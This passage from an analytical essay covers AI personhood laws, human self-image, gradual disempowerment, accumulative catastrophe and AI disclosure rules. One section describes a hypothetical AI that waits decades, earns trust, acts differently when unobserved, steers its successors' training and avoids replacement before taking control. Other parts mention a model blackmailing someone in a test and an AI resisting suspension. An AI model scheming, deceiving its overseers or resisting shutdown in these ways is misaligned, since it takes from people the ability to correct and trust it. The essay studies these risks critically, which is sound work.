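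North Dakota's ban on legal personhood for AI became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah followed in 2024 with a statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted*, that bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. On 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type from the definition of "person" throughout its code.

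More states may bar AI systems from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022, including one in Wisconsin that would have stopped AI systems from marrying. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April. The idea isn't confined to one party. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky Democrat is introducing a bill that would also prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

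These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems did not already have legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising it in a future case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Some newer bills go further and address whether AI systems are sentient. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a clause that would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. The bill's sponsor has argued that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. That is true, but a talking donkey might well have interests, as donkeys already do. A legislature can decide who may own property because ownership is a legal arrangement, but its vote doesn't determine whether something feels pain,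 so a law declaring AI systems nonsentient could be wrong.

The law doesn't decide personhood by species alone either. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's code gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as born ones. Belonging to the human species matters a great deal there, but a company in Utah is also a legal person without being human.

AI may also be able to get around the bans through companies. AI Frontiers points out that the state laws do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation, so an AI could perhaps control a legal person without being one. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) says Delaware is exploring a form of company that a single AI agent would run.

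Argentina's government has gone further than Delaware. In late May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", and Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei then publicly argued with Harari over it. AI agents or robots would run these companies, which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. But *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that even the most autonomous version requires a human representative for acts that need a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. The bill was still a proposal in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who feared it would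 let people escape responsibility. So far, a few states have answered no to Harari's question in advance, and one government has proposed a heavily qualified yes.

### Personhood as a bundle

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems. They think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI really is a person. Societies can split the bundle, so an AI might be able to sign contracts and be liable for damage but not vote, without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

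Two of their precedents show how different the bundles of rights and duties can be. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. This gives the ship duties but hardly any rights. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor to whom they owe care. That status protects the river and gives it hardly any duties, and as with the ship, nobody had to believe it was conscious.

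Suppose one of the artificial neighbours outlives its owner, earns enough to pay for its own computing, and carelessly fells a tree onto a car. The car's owner has nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues would treat this neighbour somewhat like the ship, as a registered entity with money that a court can seize. They also borrow the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. An AI could be required to hold a similar fund, or insurance, before trading.

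When new legal entities cost almost nothing to create, a cap on liability can leave victims with little compensation. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). For example, if a firm with $1 million in assets runs 100 agents and one causes $500,000 of damage, the victim can recover all of it. If each agent is instead a separate legal person with $10,000 of its own, the firm has still committed $1 million, but the victim can recover only $10,000. Many agents also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together, which defeats the purpose of pooling risk. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive matters most, and under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

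Leibo and colleagues also recognise that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under a new name. They want registers, deposits and non-transferable identities to recreate for AIs the constraints that humans face because they have one body and one reputation. A maker who must build all this before an AI can be punished might reasonably ask whether it would be simpler to hold a human responsible for every AI. Leibo and colleagues reply that owners die, hide or cannot be identified. That is true, but a state could switch off any AI that had no owner.

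Leibo and colleagues' philosophy is more controversial than their legal proposals. They deny that there is any fact about what a person really is, beyond what a community recognises. If they are right, it is hard to say what was wrong with societies that refused to recognise slaves as persons. They can answer that people learned from painful experience how much cruelty such refusals permit. But someone who counts the slaves' suffering as a reason to change the rule has already accepted that slaves matter, whatever their community thought. The bundle is therefore a good account of legal personhood, including that of ships and rivers, but a poor account of moral status.

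A change in the law could still affect how people see AI. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Ofosu and colleagues (2019), which tracked anti-gay bias as American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times. Bias was already falling, and it fell faster after a state legalised same-sex marriage. But in states that had not done so before the Supreme Court legalised it nationally, bias rose after the ruling. Similarly, recognising AIs as persons might make people more accepting of them in a country that chose to do so, and more hostile in one that had it imposed.

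### How people redraw the picture of humanity

Of the four senses, self-image is the only one that psychologists can easily test in a laboratory. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) first identified attributes that people think humans share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and attributes they think only humans have, such as a sense of humour and relationships. They then asked participants to rate how essential each attribute was to being human. Participants who had first read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had not.

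This changes people's picture of humanity in a way that keeps machines out. When an AI acquires an ability, people attach less importance to that ability and more to whatever the AI still lacks, much as scientists did with the chimpanzees' tools. The finding supports Harari's claim that humans will have to stop defining themselves by words and thought, but it counts against his prediction that their identity will collapse, because people seem quite able to base it on something else. However, the experiment measured ratings just after people had read an article, and a lasting change in how a society sees itself would take much longer to establish.

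The town also creates a difficulty that an article about AI in 2023 did not, because its artificial neighbours are funny, affectionate and loyal. People who wanted to keep humanity distinctive could no longer rely on humour and relationships. They would need something that behaviour can't imitate, perhaps birth, death, a living body or consciousness. Seth's view that consciousness probably belongs to life would help their case. Their definition of humanity would then be much closer to the biological species.

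Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in 2025, reports five studies of how people respond to machines that seem to have social and emotional abilities. In one, some participants watched a humanoid robot dance, and others watched it run an obstacle course. People who saw emotional abilities in a machine thought of it as more human and of actual people as slightly less human. They also became more willing to accept harsh treatment of employees. Kim and McGill suggest that the cause is assimilation, in which people who see two things as similar come to judge them as even more alike. The effect was weaker when a machine's abilities were intellectual, or too far from anything a person could do.

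The two results are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to humanity in general, while Kim and McGill asked how much humanity people see in others. A resident of the town could insist more than ever that love is what makes us human and still become curter with a cashier.

Machines can also bring people together. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of the growing number of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions, apparently because the differences between humans seemed smaller when compared with machines. In an economic simulation, participants also divided wages more equally between their own group and others.

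Which of these reactions is stronger probably depends on how the machines appear to people. Jackson's robots were an alien workforce, while Kim and McGill's most damaging machines were the ones with feelings. If that explains the difference, an AI that acts like a good neighbour is more likely to lower people's view of each other than one that is obviously a machine. Companies also have the strongest commercial reason to build the neighbourly kind. But the exposures in these experiments were brief, and none of the experiments followed people who had lived or worked with a sociable machine for years. The effect could fade as the novelty wears off.

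### Whether a wider idea of personhood would be progress

Societies have often been wrong about who deserves full rights. Aristotle thought women and slaves unfit to take part in the life of the city, and since the eighteenth century Western countries have extended full rights to one excluded group after another. Defenders of each exclusion appealed to the nature of the people excluded. An artificial neighbour that had lived in the town for thirty years, and could explain why it did not want to be deleted, might see the residents' appeal to biology as the same kind of argument. Schliesser mentions people who would go further, counting as a person anything that can usefully be treated as having beliefs and redesigning society accordingly. On their view, Dennett and Harari are resisting progress and will fail.

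Comparing the exclusion of AIs to the past exclusion of women and slaves assumes that AIs can suffer, which is still an open question. Women and slaves could suffer, and those who excluded them had every opportunity to notice. An AI's ability to plead for itself is weak evidence that it can suffer, because its makers trained it on human pleas. Past mistakes are a good reason to investigate carefully before deciding, but they don't give us grounds to expect that AIs can suffer.

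Hoel and Aguirre argue that AI systems do not currently qualify as natural persons, who have inalienable rights because of what they are. They distinguish natural persons from "juristic" persons such as companies, which have rights because this is convenient. Lawyers often trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who allowed monasteries certain rights, but of a different kind, because a monastery has no soul. For Hoel and Aguirre, an AI would qualify as a natural person only if it had a unified consciousness that lasted over time and could feel good or bad. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not qualify, because today's systems increasingly work as swarms with no single enduring subject.

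The town illustrates that last objection. If one model runs all 100 artificial neighbours, it isn't clear whether the town has gained 100 persons, one or none. If each neighbour counted as a person and could vote, a company that switched on another 801 overnight would have a majority over the town's 900 humans. Hoel and Aguirre fear that even limited corporate rights would lead by small steps to a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. AI Frontiers accepts that the danger is real but argues that it depends on which rights are granted, and that a state could deny AIs the vote while still allowing them some other legal status.

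Safety is another reason to refuse AI systems rights. Harari and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio are among those who worry that an AI with rights could not lawfully be shut down. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that American law constantly balances competing rights. They think it would be hard to justify permanently deleting an AI person, but that the law would nearly always permit a reversible suspension that preserved the AI's data. No human being can be paused and restarted unharmed, so an AI's right to life might be easier to reconcile with public safety than a person's. This legal argument does not show that anyone could suspend a capable system that resisted, or find every copy of it.

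Widening the definition of personhood might also harm the people it already covers. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argues that the proper comparison for robot rights is corporate rights, which have strengthened capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Leibo and colleagues favour giving some AIs a limited legal status, but they devote a chapter to the danger that counting machines as persons could make humans seem less special. They imagine poor people selling their biometric credentials to rich AIs, until others doubt that anyone poor is authentically human. This scenario is speculative, but Kim and McGill's results give the general fear some support.

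A definition meant to keep machines out can also exclude some humans. If people respond to clever AI by deciding that warmth and humour are what make us human, then someone who is severely depressed, or who finds relationships difficult, may seem to fall short. Definitions based on reason likewise excluded infants and people with dementia. Species membership is a good rule for avoiding this because it includes every human regardless of ability, but it doesn't settle whether anything else should be included. The town could therefore guarantee its 900 humans their full rights on the basis of species alone and still have to find out whether it would be cruel to switch off the neighbour at number 12.

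## Would the change be gradual, unopposed and irreversible?

Most of the effects researchers have measured so far are small. Podcasters said "delve" more often for a while, and people who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with real social contact afterward. Premise 5 requires far more than that, because the change must be grave, meet too little resistance and be hard to undo. Two models describe how a long series of modest steps could produce such a change. In one, people lose influence because nobody needs them any more, and in the other, harms accumulate until institutions break.

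### Ceasing to be needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think most human influence is a by-product of taking part in these systems. Shops stock coffee that ordinary customers can afford because those customers have wages, and they have wages because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century.

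Under gradual disempowerment, AI removes this need step by step:

1. AI does more jobs better or more cheaply, and firms that insist on human oversight lose to rivals that don't.
2. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what they want. Students stop training for work they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement.
3. The state gets more of its tax from AI and less from workers. It also needs fewer human officials, police and soldiers, any of whom could have refused an order.
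4. AI makes and spreads more of the culture. Until now, a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI can keep alive no longer has that limit.
5. Each loss weakens the defences elsewhere. Companies spend their new wealth on lobbying, for example, and citizens who live on state payments have less hold over the state.

None of this requires anyone to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the third step to states that live on oil money, which tend to listen less to their citizens. One of them, David Duvenaud, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Norway is one exception to the oil comparison, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

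Sociable agents play a part mainly at the fourth step. Kulveit and colleagues write that the average person lacks easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding, and that AI can supply them. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who stay out of it lose more of their social life. Societies have also had no time to develop "cultural antibodies", like the wariness people slowly learned towards spam.

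Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI agents were always disclosed as AI. It could also happen without AI blending into society, because the economic steps don't need sociable agents. A nameless accounting program replaces a bookkeeper just as well as a sociable agent does. Sociable agents add access to roles that people might otherwise have kept for humans, such as therapist, teacher or friend.

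### Harms that pile up

An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or damages its prospects beyond recovery. Writers on AI usually imagine it as a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse.

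She takes the steps from systems analysis. A local fault spreads through the connections between institutions, and other faults amplify it. Past some threshold, a small disturbance produces a large and sudden change. A failed power station can bring down a whole grid in this way, because its load shifts to other stations and overloads them.

Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then AI assistants make decisions for people and keep them company. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content is so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left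 the public too divided to restore order, and governments with crises at home can't coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's model, the social role of AI is mostly deceptive. Assistants steadily influence people's opinions and adapt to their reactions, and forged messages imitate friends and relatives until private correspondence is no longer reliable. Labels that reliably identified AI output would remove part of this danger but do little about the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In that process, people could lose their influence while the economy booms, whereas Kasirzadeh's model ends in a visible collapse.

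The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It combines several disasters, and losing 40% of jobs might cause a crisis even if people had not befriended AI. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy was growing again the following year.

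### Jedlička's missing brakes

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both models more broadly, arguing that the only feedback they include is the kind that makes the risk worse. In both, a society slides towards disaster and nobody in it does much to stop it.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *D* be the damage to a society's institutions, *h* the new damage each year, and *r* the share of existing damage that people repair each year:

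$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)\,D_t + h$$

If AI adds *h* points of damage a year and people repair a fraction *r* of the total each year, damage levels off at *h*/*r*. With *h* at 5 points and repair at 20%, it levels off at 25. If collapse comes at 60, this society never collapses, although AI harms it every year. If repair then drops to 5%, damage rises from 25 toward 100 and passes 60 after 13 years. But if people react by preventing half of the new harm, damage levels off at 50 and the society still doesn't collapse. A forecast that leaves out repair and reaction will predict collapse in all three cases.

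Jedlička thinks the models leave out four things in particular.

**Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe is happening. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers think it is about to and withdraw their money. Whether AI caused a round of lay-offs may likewise matter less than who or what the public blames for it.

**Organised resistance.** English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and industrial action. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a future conflict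 between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

**Differences between countries.** Kulveit and colleagues expect human disempowerment to be "global and permanent". Jedlička expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more, China's Communist Party controls AI deployment more tightly, and the United States leaves more to companies.

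People who feel that a bossy or intrusive AI helper threatens their freedom may resist it for that reason alone, a response called reactance. Others will grow attached to theirs, so the same product can create both supporters and opponents.

Jedlička's charge that there are no brakes at all is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's diagram, the line of rising severity zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she says that negative feedback, which counteracts a change, might eventually fail to contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and revolution, and explain why they expect each to weaken. But Jedlička is right about the emphasis. When Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, their resistance makes things worse by leading governments to watch them more closely.

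His historical examples make an unopposed transition unlikely, but they don't show that opposition would succeed. As he concedes, machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Power looms, for example, spread despite the Luddites' resistance.

### The social singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms everything. Jedlička proposes that the social upheaval people usually expect afterwards could come first. He calls this a "social singularity", a rupture that people cause by acting as though the technological singularity were near or inevitable.

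If voters became convinced that machines would take most jobs within five years, they might elect a government that closed data centres, and the machines would never arrive. Belief in the forecast would then have prevented it from coming true. If a government became convinced that its rival would soon have such machines, it might spend heavily on its own programme and drop its safety rules, and the machines would arrive sooner. In both cases the expectation would change history before the technology did. Jedlička counts such a reaction as a social singularity only if it is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protest and regulatory delay.

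This idea is a useful correction to forecasts in which people only react to events, but it is difficult to test. Jedlička gives no measure of when a reaction is large enough to qualify, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment might proceed roughly as predicted for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue". Neither a decade of calm nor a revolution would therefore count against the idea. It is better judged as a way to widen the range of futures that forecasters consider, which is how he presents it, than as a predictive model.

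### Whether resistance keeps its force

Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh appears to have answered Jedlička directly, but Kulveit had already replied to similar objections in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025). He compares them to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. When he says that people will lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he asks why the state would still care, they point to democratic culture, and when he asks what will sustain the culture, they go back to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but he argues that the economy, the state and culture all depend on people being needed, so all three may weaken together.

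This also applies to resistance. The screenwriters' strike worked because studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked equally well, the writers could strike for a year and cost the studios little. On this view, resistance today is a poor guide to the future because employers still need workers. Jedlička might reply that people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on the pensioners' children. The disagreement is partly about timing, because early resistance may succeed where the same resistance twenty years later would not.

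The researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument but doubts its conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI earns no wages, the income will go to the human owners of capital. That would leave most people powerless and a few extremely powerful, which is bad but different from all of humanity losing power. He also asks why presidents and chief executives would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

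Kulveit replied in the discussion below the essay that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing real power over it. Britain's taxes are still collected in the king's name, as they were in the Middle Ages, but the king now has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II was deposed. This history counts against the idea that such a change would be smooth or unopposed, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since the kings lost despite resisting.

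Davidson also raises an objection that bears directly on premise 5. If the process is gradual, people can watch it unfold and respond with better knowledge than they have today, perhaps with AI's help. In the same discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors described how leaders could lose control. Someone might accept being rich and powerful now in exchange for an AI taking over later, and anyone who refuses such a bargain may fall behind those who accept. This weakens Davidson's objection because it could also explain why people might see a problem coming and still not act.

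### Disapproval and use

Public opinion is already fairly hostile to AI, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults consider the pace too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% consider it too slow. A single poll's results can depend on its wording, but Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in each.

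Some institutions have acted on such feelings. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These bans are stronger evidence of opposition than a poll, because a school that gives up a tool loses its benefits.

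There are smaller signs of resistance too. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, some participants refused to let a chatbot write any of their essay. The claim that the change would meet no resistance is already false, because people do push back, including against systems they know to be machines. Whether they push back enough depends on whether the resistance changes what people do.

Opposition has not stopped AI from spreading so far, and more than a billion people now use it. Users may value it more than they say, but people can also sincerely dislike a development and still take part in it. Suppose 100 people apply for similar jobs. Each person who uses AI to polish an application gains 5 points but also lowers every applicant's total by 0.1 points, because employers come to trust applications less. Each applicant does better by using AI, yet if all 100 use it, each ends up 5 points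 worse off than if no one had.

| What happens | Result for each user | Result for each abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | – | 0 |
| One person uses AI | +4.9 | −0.1 |
| All but one use AI | −4.9 | −9.9 |
| Everyone uses AI | −5 | – |

Every applicant would prefer that nobody used it, but each does better by using it, whatever the others do. A poll could therefore accurately find that all of them disapprove of it and all of them use it.

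A shared rule can solve this problem when individual restraint can't. The school bans are an attempt at such a rule, and the screenwriters obtained one. Disapproval may therefore have little effect for years, then a sudden effect once a government or a union turns it into a rule. But although 64% of adults agree that AI is moving too fast, that figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over it or which restrictions they would accept.

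The same reasoning applies less well to companionship. Someone who confides in a chatbot gains no advantage over her friends, and she can stop without falling behind. She may continue because she is attached to it, or because her friends have become busy with their own chatbots.

### What people could still undo

Economists speak of lock-in when a choice becomes too costly to reverse, even if people would now choose differently. The cause is often an accident of timing. Jedlička's example is railway track gauge. Britain settled on one gauge with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the United States adopted it largely because the Union won the Civil War. Once thousands of miles of track existed, changing the gauge would have meant rebuilding almost everything. Lock-in can also be harmless, as in this case, because passengers hardly care how far apart the rails are.

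The changes that this argument predicts differ a great deal in how long people could still reverse them:

| Change | How people could reverse it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot words in everyday speech | Stop using them | Nobody notices the habit |
| An agent with a job title | The company withdraws it | The staff who did the work have left |
| AI in schools | A district bans it | Teachers no longer know how to teach without it |
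| Legal status for AI systems | Parliament repeals the law | Many people's contracts and property depend on it |
| Automated police and soldiers | The government rehires humans | The government prefers forces that can't refuse orders |
| Children's reliance on AI helpers | Parents raise the next children differently | The parents grew up with AI helpers themselves |

A law can reverse most of these changes while people who remember the old way are still working. If a profession stops admitting trainees and careers last 40 years, half its members remain after 20 years and none after 40. Reversal could become difficult sooner, because the people who train others are often the most experienced and so retire first.

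Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. In this account, people who no longer make decisions lose the capacity to make them. Without that capacity they cannot challenge what AI decides, so the loss becomes irreversible.

The early steps of the argument are plausible, but the last, that the change would be irreversible, is too hasty. People can relearn a lost skill if someone has kept it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly from fear that an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. It had textbooks, and other sailors had never stopped using the method. The loss would be irreversible only if the skill disappeared nearly everywhere or those in power prevented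 people from using it. Jedlička's point about differences between countries therefore matters more than it first seems. A country that adopts AI slowly could preserve skills and institutions that others later want back. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would lose out to its competitors, since the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least influence.

Habits formed in childhood are harder to judge. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security while separated from their mothers. Bonding over a few days doesn't show how children who grew up with such robots would live as adults. But if growing up with AI helpers does lasting harm, society would learn of it about twenty years late, when new laws could protect only later children.

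*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on institutions already serving people well enough for corrections to work. If institutions serve people badly now, citizens have less to lose, but also weaker means of recovering what they lose.

### An AI that waits

All of this assumes that nobody intends the result. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a planned version in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He argues that a hostile and very capable AI would have little reason to attack early. It doesn't age, so it could spend decades being useful, earning trust and making itself essential to power grids, finance and hospitals. By the time it acted, people could no longer manage without it.

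From the outside, a patient AI's hidden plan would look almost exactly like unplanned drift, since both would produce growing dependence, good service and few alarming incidents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. An AI with such a plan would want people to classify it that way. Good behaviour is therefore nearly useless as evidence of which is happening. If a decade of reliable service has a 95% chance under drift and a 99% chance under a hidden plan, observing it multiplies the odds of a plan by only 1.04.

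Other evidence could separate the two better:

- Drift should follow incentives. Agents would spread fastest where they save money, and retreat when they don't. A planner would also seek positions that gave it leverage but brought no commercial benefit.
- A planner should behave differently when it believes that nobody is watching and that an opportunity is real. Researchers can stage such situations, though a capable system might recognise the test.
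- A plan has to exist somewhere. Researchers who can read a model's internal workings might find it, or find the system steering its successors' training.

A plan that takes decades would also be hard to carry out because companies replace their models every year or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Each model would have to pass the plan on to its successor or avoid being replaced. An AI would also have reason to act sooner if it expected to be retired or thought a rival system might act first.

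In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that language models have learned threats and coercion from records of how humans treat each other, so a model that blackmails somebody in a test need not have alien goals. Their main worry is that advanced AI will amplify ordinary human conflicts and remove the delays that used to give people time to correct mistakes. This is nearly the reverse of Yampolskiy's picture, because it involves no hostile planner and leaves people less time to correct mistakes. There is currently no good evidence of an AI carrying out a plan over decades, and ordinary incentives are enough to explain why people adopt AI.

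### When change becomes catastrophe

Many people will dislike living among artificial colleagues and companions, but that doesn't make it a catastrophe. People disliked the railway and the telephone too. A later generation's approval wouldn't prove the change was good either, because the change might have shaped what they want. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

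They distinguish two degrees of loss. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic freedom or basic needs such as food, land and energy, because AI-run systems outbid or ignore them. Nearly everyone would call that a catastrophe. In relative disempowerment, people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if human households go from commanding 80 units of an economy of 100 to 160 units of an economy of 1,600, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 80% to 10%.

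Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody is worse off, because humanity could no longer direct most resources to its own ends. They are more hesitant about culture. They compare the future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work and reach wider audiences than before, but which remain marginal in the states around them. They grant that such an outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

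Davidson goes further. He thinks that because humans govern selfishly and often incompetently, it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that reliably acted in people's interests. The disagreement is about whether control matters for its own sake or only for what it brings. Even on Davidson's view, there is a practical reason to care about control, because a population that has given it up has no remedy if it has misjudged the AI.

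A social change can reasonably be called catastrophic when it either leaves people very badly off or cuts off most of what they could have become, and they can't reverse it even if most of them want to. Uniform prose and cheerful websites fall far short of that standard. Widespread reliance on AI companions could do serious harm without being catastrophic, as long as people can still turn back to one another. An automated state that no longer needed its citizens and that they could no longer vote out would qualify.

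How soon anyone might reach that line depends on how quickly AI's effects spread through society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They urge governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their proposals are meant to raise the rate of repair in the earlier calculation.

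If they are right, there is more time to notice and correct mistakes than Sornette and colleagues expect. But slow change could still lead to disempowerment, because the gradual disempowerment scenario also involves organisations changing one decision at a time. The argument also fits some parts of society better than others. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers before AI can run a ward. Nobody has to approve a friendship with a chatbot, so private life could change well before institutions do.

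## Keeping people and machines distinguishable

Legislators have done more about undisclosed agents than about any other part of the argument. Disclosure rules and marks in AI output are meant to block the version of premise 1 in which AI systems pass as human. Liability and proof of personhood address premise 2 by making undisclosed agents expensive or limiting how many one operator can run.

### Dennett's remedies

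Dennett wanted a ban on making counterfeit people and passing them along. One of the two ways he proposed to make it work was to build a mark into everything AI produces. He modelled this on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that photocopiers detect and will not copy. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) quotes a further requirement of this approach, that makers of phones, computers and televisions install software that interrupts any fake message with a warning.

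Mints put security features on genuine banknotes, so a note without them looks suspicious. Dennett would instead mark the fakes, so a counterfeiter could make a message look genuine by leaving the mark off. Dennett saw this problem and, as Daily Nous reports, called for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables a watermark or passes on technology without one. Such penalties would deter a company with offices and a bank account more than a scammer abroad.

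Dennett's other proposal was strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove negligence or bad intent. He would have made AI companies liable for any misuse of their products, and of "the products of their products". Schliesser points out that strict liability is already common for defective goods. Dennett's version goes much further, since a company that released a model for anyone to modify would be liable for what others built with it.

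Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold the people and companies that use AI agents mainly responsible. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and they argue that an AI agent has no intentions. They would therefore hold its users to objective standards, such as negligence, strict liability or, when the agent acts as a trusted adviser, the highest level of care. This works well when a firm's agent misleads a customer, but less well when the user is an untraceable fraudster. That is the best reason to hold the maker responsible, as Dennett does.

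Either version needs a victim with a measurable loss, such as a pensioner who sends her savings to an avatar. If a million people each become slightly less willing to trust strangers, none of them has much of a case.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union chose disclosure over a general ban. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Three of its duties matter here:

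- Companies that provide AI systems which deal directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The exception is when this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output.
- Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

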